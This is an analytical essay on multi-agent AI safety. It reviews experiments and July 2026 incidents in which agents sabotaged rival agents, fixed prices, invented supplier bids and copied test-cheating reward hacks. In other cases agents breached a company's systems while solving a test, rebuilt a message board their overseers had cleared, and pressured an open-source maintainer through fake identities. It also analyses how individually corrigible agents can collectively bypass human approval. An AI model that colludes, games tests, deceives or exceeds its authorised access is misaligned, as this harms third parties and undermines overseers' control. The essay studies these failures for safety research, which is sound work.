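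Anthropic concludes that good coordination doesn't follow naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual models, but the experiment only partly supports this. Sabotaging a colleague's work is bad behaviour by an individual agent, so an advocate of single-model safety could fairly say that these models were not aligned. Mythos 5's record also suggests that a better model can end most such conflicts without any new institution. To tell whether individual misalignment explains the conflicts, the researchers would have to measure how each model behaves alone and check whether the best-behaved ones also behave best with other agents. Ordinary security might have helped too, since a careful company wouldn't normally give three agents with conflicting jobs the power to lock each other out.

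The truces raise the harder question of when an agent should disobey its user. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the software ran fastest or best. The agent using the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. That was probably better than four hours of sabotage, but the users had not agreed to it. Strict obedience would have kept the agents fighting, but an agent that always gave way would be useless to its user. Developers who want to make each model safe still have to decide how it should treat other people's agents.

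A pricing experiment shows the limits of obedience more clearly. Anthropic put three to eight profit-maximising agents in a market. When the agents had a private channel, they openly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. A developer could train its models to refuse explicit price agreements, whatever their principals want. Price matching is a harder case, because competition law often tolerates it among sellers who never communicate.

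### Whether groups can do more than individuals

If groups of agents had dangerous abilities that single agents lack, testing each model alone would not be enough. Anthropic investigated this by having agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one setup, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. In the other, agents worked independently on parts of the code that researchers had assigned.

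With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the coordinated agents also processed more tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), 27 million compared with 6.5 million. They found about 10 flaws per million tokens, while the independent agents found about 3. The coordinated agents could also search more of the code, and about half of the flaws they found were outside the main directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the amount of computation used.

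The experiment therefore doesn't show that coordination makes agents better at finding flaws for the same amount of computation. The coordinated agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. But the coordinated agents built their own tools and specialised, so Anthropic predicts that coordination will work better in future. Anderson adds that real attackers gain more from working in parallel, because they can do more before anyone responds.

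On other tasks, groups do much worse than a single agent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result. The first two rows come from Anthropic's experiment and the rest from *Worse Together*.

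| Task | Model | One agent | Separate agents who can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better option from scattered facts | Mythos 5 | Nearly 100% | About 85% |
| Choose the better option from scattered facts | Other Claude models | Nearly 100% | 17–36% |
| Share a computing budget among 4–16 researchers | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Get software fixes approved before a deadline | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
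| Book urgent patients into a full clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |

Most of these failures involve no dishonesty. In the computing task, agents often did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. This is miscoordination among well-meaning agents, which a test of honesty or obedience would not detect. But wasted computing time is far from catastrophic, and Mythos 5's result on the first task suggests that better models may solve part of the problem, as Hammond and colleagues predicted.

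The remedies give each side some support, because the clinic needed a change in how each agent behaved and the computing team needed a leader. At the clinic, clearer instructions to each agent, such as booking the patient before ending the call, raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%. That was higher than the single agent's score, although the single agent was tested without those instructions. The team sharing a computing budget did better when the researchers added a leader with no jobs of its own. When told to put the most valuable jobs first, the leader helped teams of four and eight outperform the single agent, but not teams of sixteen.

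The single agent also saw every user's request, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce among rivals. Researchers in one laboratory might accept a shared agent, but two competing banks would not, so for the banks the comparison mostly measures how much they lose by staying separate.

The choice of model still made a large difference. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. This is the best evidence in *Worse Together* for making each model safe first, because the agents had the same tools and the same incentive to interfere. Yet Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with such interference usually scored higher in total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A company that selected models only by a team's output could therefore choose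 the ones that interfere with other users' jobs.

### What system cards test

A system card is the safety report an AI company publishes with a new model. It would be a natural place to report how the model treats other people's agents, but few cards cover this. In August 2026, Anderson found only two exceptions. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of multi-agent abilities, and some cards included Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

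That count seems slightly too low. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reported that a model working with subagents scored 93.3% on a web-browsing test, higher than any single-agent version. But this measures what a team can do for one operator and doesn't show how the model would treat other people's agents.

The safety tests mostly concern one agent facing a malicious person or hostile text. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic summarises its agent safety work as tests of harmful uses of coding and computer-use agents, influence campaigns run by AI, and resistance to hidden instructions. Anderson's survey predates Anthropic's September and November cards, but Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again lists influence campaigns and hidden instructions under agent safety.

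Hidden instructions matter in groups because another agent could send them. But an agent that resists them may still agree to fix prices or sabotage a rival, or do nothing because it expects someone else to act. Anderson points out that a test of one agent may reveal a worrying tendency but can't show how a large group would develop. Monitoring has a similar limitation. As far as Anderson knows, every current system tracks each agent's actions separately, so it can miss a harmful task that someone has divided among several agents.

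Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, which developers could run before releasing a model. The scenarios cover shared budgets, clinic bookings and group orders for users whose goals are mostly compatible. Developers would also need a test closer to the conflicting rewrites or the pricing game, with other companies' models taking part, to learn how a model behaves towards real rivals. Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models, but many of the agents that its customers' agents meet will come from other companies.

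## Do safe agents add up to a safe group?

Testing agents one at a time is enough only if what a developer learns about one agent also holds for the group. Some properties carry over. If every agent refuses to write malicious code, whatever it has read and whoever asks, then none will write it as part of the group. But a test of a single agent covers only situations the agent meets alone, and the agent may behave differently once it sees what others are doing.

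Some harms come from combining agents, even if none of them changes its behaviour. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, two models together produced vulnerable code. Anderson warns that a group may also lack a safety property that all its members have.

### Two agents and an off switch

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

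They build on an older model of a single agent with three options: act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting is worth some amount *u* to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows *u*, but the agent has only an estimate. Waiting helps because the person will usually block a harmful action, but they may also block a good one by mistake. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as acting at once or switching off.

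Suppose the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if *μ* is between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, it waits when *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it is confident enough in the action to go ahead without asking.

An early version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives an example of what a second agent can change. Two countries' cyber-defence systems detect the same threat, and each can respond at once or consult its government first.

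| | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First system waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First system is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each system is corrigible alone. If both are on and both wait, each gets 6, and neither gains by acting instead. But if one acts, the other gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, so both acting is also an equilibrium, even though each would get more if both waited. A system has a higher expected payoff from acting if it estimates that the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. In Clifton's terms, the only motive for acting is fear, since a system that acts while the other waits gets 4 instead of 6.

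The problem can also arise under a single overseer. In the published paper, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm gets 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If the other agent is off, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits.

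When both agents are present, they launch without asking. If one waits, the manager could run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money, so each launches first to prevent that. By their own estimates, the agents would have earned 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited, but they now expect −0.10 and 0.10. In this example, an agent on its own only very slightly prefers waiting, but the problem doesn't depend on that. By the paper's formula, both launching is still an equilibrium if each agent expects 0.35 from its own campaign and −0.35 from the other.

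Corrigibility does carry over to the group if the payoffs are additive, meaning that running both campaigns is worth exactly the sum of running each alone. One agent's choice then doesn't affect what the other gains by waiting. Agrawal and colleagues proved this for any number of agents, but they consider the result fragile. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55 by launching. That is over the limit of 0.5, so it stops waiting. An agent that expected only 0.1 would still wait, which suggests that a wide safety margin gives some protection.

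The analysis of when corrigibility carries over mostly concerns two agents that choose simultaneously, can't communicate and know each other's beliefs. Real agents might agree to wait, but they might also mislead each other. A more basic limitation is that the agents in the analysis wait only because they calculate that waiting serves their goals. Developers would prefer an agent that waits even when waiting doesn't serve its goals, and such an agent would also wait in a group. The proof therefore shows that it is dangerous to rely on incentives that might change when another agent arrives, but it doesn't show whether training can produce a more dependable kind of corrigibility.

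### A hundred agents that fail 1% of the time

Suppose 100 agents each misbehave 1% of the time, whether alone or in a group. The group's safety still depends partly on whether they misbehave at the same time.

| | Independent failures | Fully correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number misbehaving | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one misbehaves | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that at least ten misbehave | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
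| Chance that all 100 misbehave | Practically zero | 1% |

A developer who tested one agent thousands of times would find that it goes rogue 1% of the time, whether agents go rogue independently or together. If a single rogue agent can do all the damage, correlation is an advantage, because a group of 100 agents then causes damage 1% of the time instead of 63%. But if the damage requires ten agents at once, perhaps because a company's staff can deal with only nine alarms, correlation raises the risk from almost zero to a serious 1%.

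Anderson worries about the second situation, because copies of a model tend to react alike. Agents might talk each other into misbehaving, or they might all read the same misleading text in a company's shared code. Either could happen without the model having a hidden goal that it pursues everywhere, so evidence against such a goal would not rule out a sudden mass failure. Anderson therefore recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

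Real groups presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. How close they come to full correlation may depend heavily on what agents can see of each other's work.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, at Harvard Business School, measured how readily agents copy each other's cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments and wrote down the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code to fit them, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

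When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where they could read the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

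| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching cheats only partly protected the group. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated themselves. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they had seen carried no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

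Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. A single planted cheater could start the spread. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, although part of this gap may be because some problems are easier to cheat on. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating carried over more often within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

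The experiments are weaker evidence than they first seem that working in a group itself makes agents misbehave. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

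When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it. All 84 did when the record attributed it to a teammate. The agents therefore seem to copy mostly because they see that the cheat worked, and only a little because they believe a teammate wrote it. A developer could find this weakness by testing one agent alone, but would have to think of giving it a doctored record.

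The choice of model also mattered. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that a model can behave well both alone and in a group, at least on this task. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. One model's good result therefore doesn't show that a company's models generally avoid cheating.

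### Honest employees in a bad firm

Vaid's agents mostly did the same job side by side. In many companies, agents will have different jobs, which creates other ways for a safety concern to get lost. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with "organisations" of agents based on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with other people's interests.

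Ten tasks called for consulting advice and were based on real cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks required software. One program had to pick the news articles that would attract the most views, although false stories attracted more than true ones. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

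With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations of agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on an ethics score. For the consulting tasks, this score was based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. People who rated a sample of the consulting proposals also found the organisations' advice less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but this accounted for only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores on the consulting tasks.

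The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent divided up each job, and an agent asked only for financial projections rarely considered who might be harmed. Second, some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had developed a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal.

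Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how far organisations' ethics scores fell below those of single agents.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The first two rows support the case for making each model safe first, because a better model nearly closed the gap there without any change to the organisation. Even in the news task, an organisation of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. But a developer who tested only a single Opus 4.5 agent would have seen the same improvement in news recommendations and missed the remaining gap.

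GPT models mostly showed no gap, but this isn't especially reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5 mini had trouble following the organisation's procedures. The tasks were designed to set profit against ethics, so they show that an organisation can behave worse than its members, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

### Ideas that agents pass on

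Agents might also spread goals unrelated to their work. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and pass them on. They used a language model to produce many versions of an idea and kept those that spread best. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others dangerous, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans.

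In one setting, six agents worked on shared software, and one of them started with an idea that could spread to the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up an idea about whales so eagerly that they abandoned their task to write code for translating whale calls. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones.

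In the other setting, agents met in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had saved in files. An idea can keep spreading if each agent that holds it converts more than one other. An agent that convinces half the agents it meets, for example, has to meet more than two. Papadopoulos and colleagues found messages that spread steadily through many meetings, but their content often changed along the way. One message about the importance of American technology turned into advice about keeping Linux computers running.

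Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would get past the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded others to give up the idea. The same methods failed to produce ideas that spread by text alone on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed for attention. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

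A short warning worked well here, but Vaid's agents ignored an explicit rule against cheating. A likely reason for the difference is that most mind viruses distract an agent from its task, while a cheat helps to complete it. If so, the warning's success is little evidence that warnings would stop agents that misbehave to finish their assigned work. Anderson also suggests that ideas created in a laboratory may not resemble those that would arise and spread among real agents.

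### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that were trying to complete an assigned task attacked a real company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

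OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models got into Hugging Face's production database while looking for a solution to the test. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that agents had already used an internal software system to communicate in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in that system in early July.

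Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over roughly four and a half days, according to Dubach, who relays the company's timeline. The investigators found no unauthorised change in any software the company had shipped. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

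At a security conference in August, OpenAI's researchers showed that agents had called themselves a "swarm" and used attack methods that other agents had shared. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI cleared the agents' message board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem during its own cybersecurity tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure its maintainer.

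The institute says it contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison, it says that the attempts failed and no harm is known to have resulted. The institute also says it is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. It nonetheless called this "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

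Anderson considers this a multi-agent incident too, because agents in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The 10 runs may therefore not be independent failures, and repeating the tests could easily produce many more failures or many fewer.

### Did the group make the agents worse?

The incidents can be read as showing that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. OpenAI's agents encouraged one another and shared methods, which may have let them succeed where a single agent would have got stuck. Anderson expects such groups to become more dangerous as agents improve. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, and a group that survives attempts to remove it is likely to be persistent. But OpenAI's agents never moved on to anything more ambitious than getting the answers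 to their test, so the incident gives this prediction only mixed support.

The other reading is that the agents were each badly behaved and happened to meet. OpenAI had switched off monitoring systems for the tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also links what the models could do to the removal of safeguards. The UK institute had disabled the misuse filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model took only two of the 19 actions. Anderson acknowledges that OpenAI's agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Honest agents may therefore never have seen the board, which may also explain why no agent is known to have tried to stop the others.

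The second reading explains more of how the OpenAI incident began, and the first explains more of how it continued. An agent's statement that it will go on because its peers are doing so is some evidence of influence, but models' stated reasons can leave out the real causes of their behaviour. Outside investigations were still under way in August. Even a complete record would not show what each agent would have done alone, because it would cover only what they did together.

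Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same task, tools and total computing budget in a sealed environment, and randomly assigning each run to one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| One agent, with no trace of others | How often the model misbehaves alone |
| One agent that can read a saved record of other agents' messages | Whether reading about misbehaviour is enough to cause it |
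| Several agents that can't communicate | Whether copies of a model fail at the same time anyway |
| Several agents that can communicate | Whether live interaction adds anything further |

If agents misbehaved just as often alone, the group's behaviour would depend mostly on how safe each model was. If a saved record of other agents' activity had the same effect as live agents, developers could keep testing agents individually but would need to show them much more of that activity. If misbehaviour rose only when agents could communicate, no test of a single agent would be enough. Researchers should run all four arrangements with and without normal monitoring and refusals to see how much the lack of these safeguards contributed.

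They should also record how many agents misbehave at once, and treat each group as a single observation, because 100 agents that copy one another provide much less evidence than 100 independent ones. The rate in the UK tests was roughly 8% of runs. Detecting an increase from 8% to 16% would take about 260 runs of each arrangement, which is far more than the institute's 122 runs in total but well within the scale of Vaid's experiments.

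A suitable place to run such a test is harder to find. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, describes the lack of realistic and reproducible testbeds as a bottleneck for the field. A testbed for agents that hack also has to be secure enough to contain them, and OpenAI's was not. Outside researchers could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Vaid was able to use, but only OpenAI can give them the unreleased model that took part in the attack.

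## Does training AIs to cooperate or compete make them safer?

Developers could respond to incidents like these by training agents to deal with each other better. But cooperative AI is "dual-use", because an agent needs many of the same skills to cooperate as it does to collude, deceive or threaten. To agree on a price, a seller's agent has to work out what the buyer wants, make a persuasive offer and give a promise the buyer can believe. It could use the same skills to work out what a rival fears, talk the rival into a cartel and make believable threats.

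The field's early answer was differential progress, meaning advancing the skills that help cooperation faster than those that mainly help deception or coercion. Dafoe and colleagues also hoped in 2020 that gains in coercive skill would largely cancel out. For example, if two agents haggling over a bicycle both become tougher, the price may not change. That argument doesn't cover cartels, because the buyers who pay the higher prices take no part in the negotiation. It also doesn't cover threats that are carried out, because they do damage even if both sides are equally good at threatening.

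### Can researchers pick out the safe skills?

The evidence is discouraging on whether understanding other agents makes AIs safer. In opponent-shaping experiments at University College London, the same training method helped both players in the Stag Hunt but let one player exploit the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent can likewise use persuasiveness to settle a dispute or to recruit for a cartel.

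Even a commitment to cooperate if the other side does can cause harm. CliqueBot makes this kind of commitment, and in the earlier example two sellers used it to keep their prices high. Researchers could build tools for these commitments and not for threats to hurt anyone who refuses to pay, but that wouldn't rule out collusion.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, which invites research proposals, lists punitiveness as a tendency that can support either cooperation or conflict. For example, fishing crews can protect a lake by punishing overfishing, but sellers can also use punishment to stop members of their cartel from cutting prices.

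None of these skills is safe in itself, and much depends on whether a deal harms people outside it. Differential progress is still a sensible way to choose between tools. Surrogate goals, for instance, are meant to make threats less harmful without making them more likely to succeed. But such work also has to keep up with the side effects of ordinary training. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites a 2025 study by Li and Shirado in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas.

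### Naming the properties that matter

In November 2025, Tilli tried to specify more precisely what researchers should measure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists 27 properties in five groups, based on a workshop at the foundation's summer retreat. The table shows one property from each group, with an example of how it could help or harm.

| Group | Example | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
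|---|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Patience, or how much the agent values later rewards | Fish left in the lake for next year | A cartel that nobody wants to break for a quick profit |
| Understanding itself and others | Judging whom to trust | Fewer payments to fraudulent suppliers | Reliable partners for a secret deal |
| Communication and commitment | Ability to reveal private information | A buyer who can prove a spending limit | Sellers who can check each other's prices |
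| Norms | Proposing new institutions | Catch limits that everyone votes on | Rules for dividing up customers |
| Strategy | Being hard to exploit | Resistance to scams | Resistance to reasonable correction |

Tilli does not say which properties are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and where it works. The list therefore does not specify what would make an agent safe. Its distinction between ability and inclination helps with the dual-use problem, because an agent can understand deception well enough to spot fraud without being inclined to commit it. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether developers can train the ability without the inclination.

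Tilli wants researchers to find out how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and to measure how much of it a given agent has. Watching agents play a cooperation game is not a very good way to do either. An agent may cooperate only because it isn't clever enough to see how it could gain by cheating, and a developer who mistook this for good character would be falsely reassured. Tilli would still use such games to test predictions, such as that agents that score high on patience will preserve the fish.

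The method could fail if the list omits or misdescribes an important property. An agent may also be trustworthy in one group but not in another, so *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, which develops the same proposal, adds properties that appear only when agents interact. Much of the work remains to be done, and Schmidt Sciences is inviting proposals on how training data and objectives shape these properties and how the properties shape groups.

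Tilli points out that current models' tendencies may be a poor guide here, because developers mostly trained them to be helpful and harmless. Agents trained to work in teams or make money could have quite different tendencies.

### Training agents to work for other agents

In subagent training, a model learns to carry out tasks that another agent assigns. If the team earns a reward for finishing the job, a subagent usually does well by following instructions and fitting in with the others. OpenAI believes this training helped make its agents defer to one another during the Hugging Face incident.

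A habit of deference would be useful when the agent in charge gives the instructions, but it would be dangerous if agents also followed instructions from a message board. Anderson thinks it is important to find out how readily agents will drop their own task for one that a group assigns. Claude agents also coordinated without permission in the UK tests, and Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training. It would be somewhat reassuring if subagent training explained most of this behaviour, because a developer could change that training. It would be more worrying if agents had learned from many kinds of task that working together is a good way to get rewards.

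OpenAI's belief is a judgement about one incident. To test it, a developer could train two copies of a model, one as a subagent and one not, and then have an unknown agent suggest a forbidden shortcut to each. The developer could also train subagents to obey an instruction from the agent in charge but refuse it from anyone else.

Anderson adds that limiting tokens or turns during subagent training could lead agents to write messages that are harder for people to read, like the codes in the GlossoGen experiment.

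### Rewarding the best contributor

A developer might instead reward each member of a team for its share of the work. Suppose two agents look for flaws in a program and divide 100 points according to how many each finds. Each finds five and gets 50 points. If the first agent had hidden a useful method from the second, the second would have found only three. The team would have found eight flaws instead of ten, but the first agent's reward would have risen to 62.5 points. The first agent could also have claimed credit for one of the flaws its teammate found and received 60 points without extra work.

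Splitting the points equally would remove an agent's reasons to hide its method and to claim credit for a flaw its teammate found, but an agent that did nothing would still get half the points. Awarding ten points for each flaw an agent finds would remove only the reason to hide its method.

Anderson expects rewards for relative contribution to encourage free-riding and false claims of credit. Agents that can see each other's work might also disguise their own to prevent others from stealing it, which would make it harder for people to check. Anderson cites no case in which such training has produced this behaviour. The nearest evidence is *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), which reports a range of harmful adversarial behaviour by models debating under competitive pressure. But that experiment only changed the models' situation, so it provides little evidence about the lasting habits they would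 learn from repeated rewards.

### The vending-machine cartel

There is more evidence about business competition, mostly from a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Its maker, Andon Labs, tests how AI agents run businesses. In the Arena, each agent manages its own vending machine at the same location, buys stock from suppliers and sets its prices. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option. The agents can email and trade with each other, and their goal is to end with as much money as possible. In the single-player version, an agent starts with $500 and runs its business for a simulated year.

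The Arena is a test, although developers could use similar tasks for training. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a rival in the Arena to propose charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and said that another competitor was already coordinating with it. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap suppliers secret. Andon Labs found that later Claude models lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

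*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of Anthropic's safety report, quotes the company as saying that it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 was more honest but much worse at business. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a worthless "membership" upgrade. The missing training may not explain all of the decline. The model did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning setting, perhaps because it then filled its working memory less often and forgot less.

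The loss of this training may have weakened the model's defences outside business too. In one of Anthropic's tests, hidden instructions succeeded 0.26% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.07% of the time against Opus 4.7. The reviewer strongly suspects that the change in training was responsible. This is a problem for attempts to make agents safe by keeping them innocent, because an agent that other agents can easily trick is also dangerous to its principal.

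Opus 4.8 still fixed prices after Anthropic removed the training, though less often than its predecessors, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours "disappeared" is too strong. In one case it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after joining an agreement, and it often threatened a price war against agents that broke agreements. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons.

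Misconduct increased again in Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June 2026. The table's second column shows what Anthropic's explanation covers.

| Model | Business training | Price-fixing | Other deception or power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Removed | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

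In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. However, a larger share of its emails were attempts to coordinate.

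Removing the training probably made Opus 4.8 more honest, since Anthropic could examine the training as well as its results. But the two models may have differed in other ways, and the explanation doesn't account for Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. The models also often knew they were in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real, so it might treat actual customers better than it did there.

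Cheating does not seem necessary for success either. GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while refunding its customers, and Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the more honest Opus 4.8. Anthropic is working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty, but its next Opus model suggests that the results may be hard to verify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of its behaviour. Days later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the model had set a Vending-Bench record of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers.

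### Contests that reward harm

Even a contest meant to promote cooperation can teach agents to hurt each other if it rewards only their rank. Suppose one agent has 50 points near the end of a tournament and the leader has 52. The trailing agent can give up one point to make the leader lose five. If the organisers paid a dollar per point, the agent would lose a dollar by doing this. But if there is only a prize for first place, the agent wins it by 49 points to 47, so even an agent that isn't spiteful has a reason to harm the leader.

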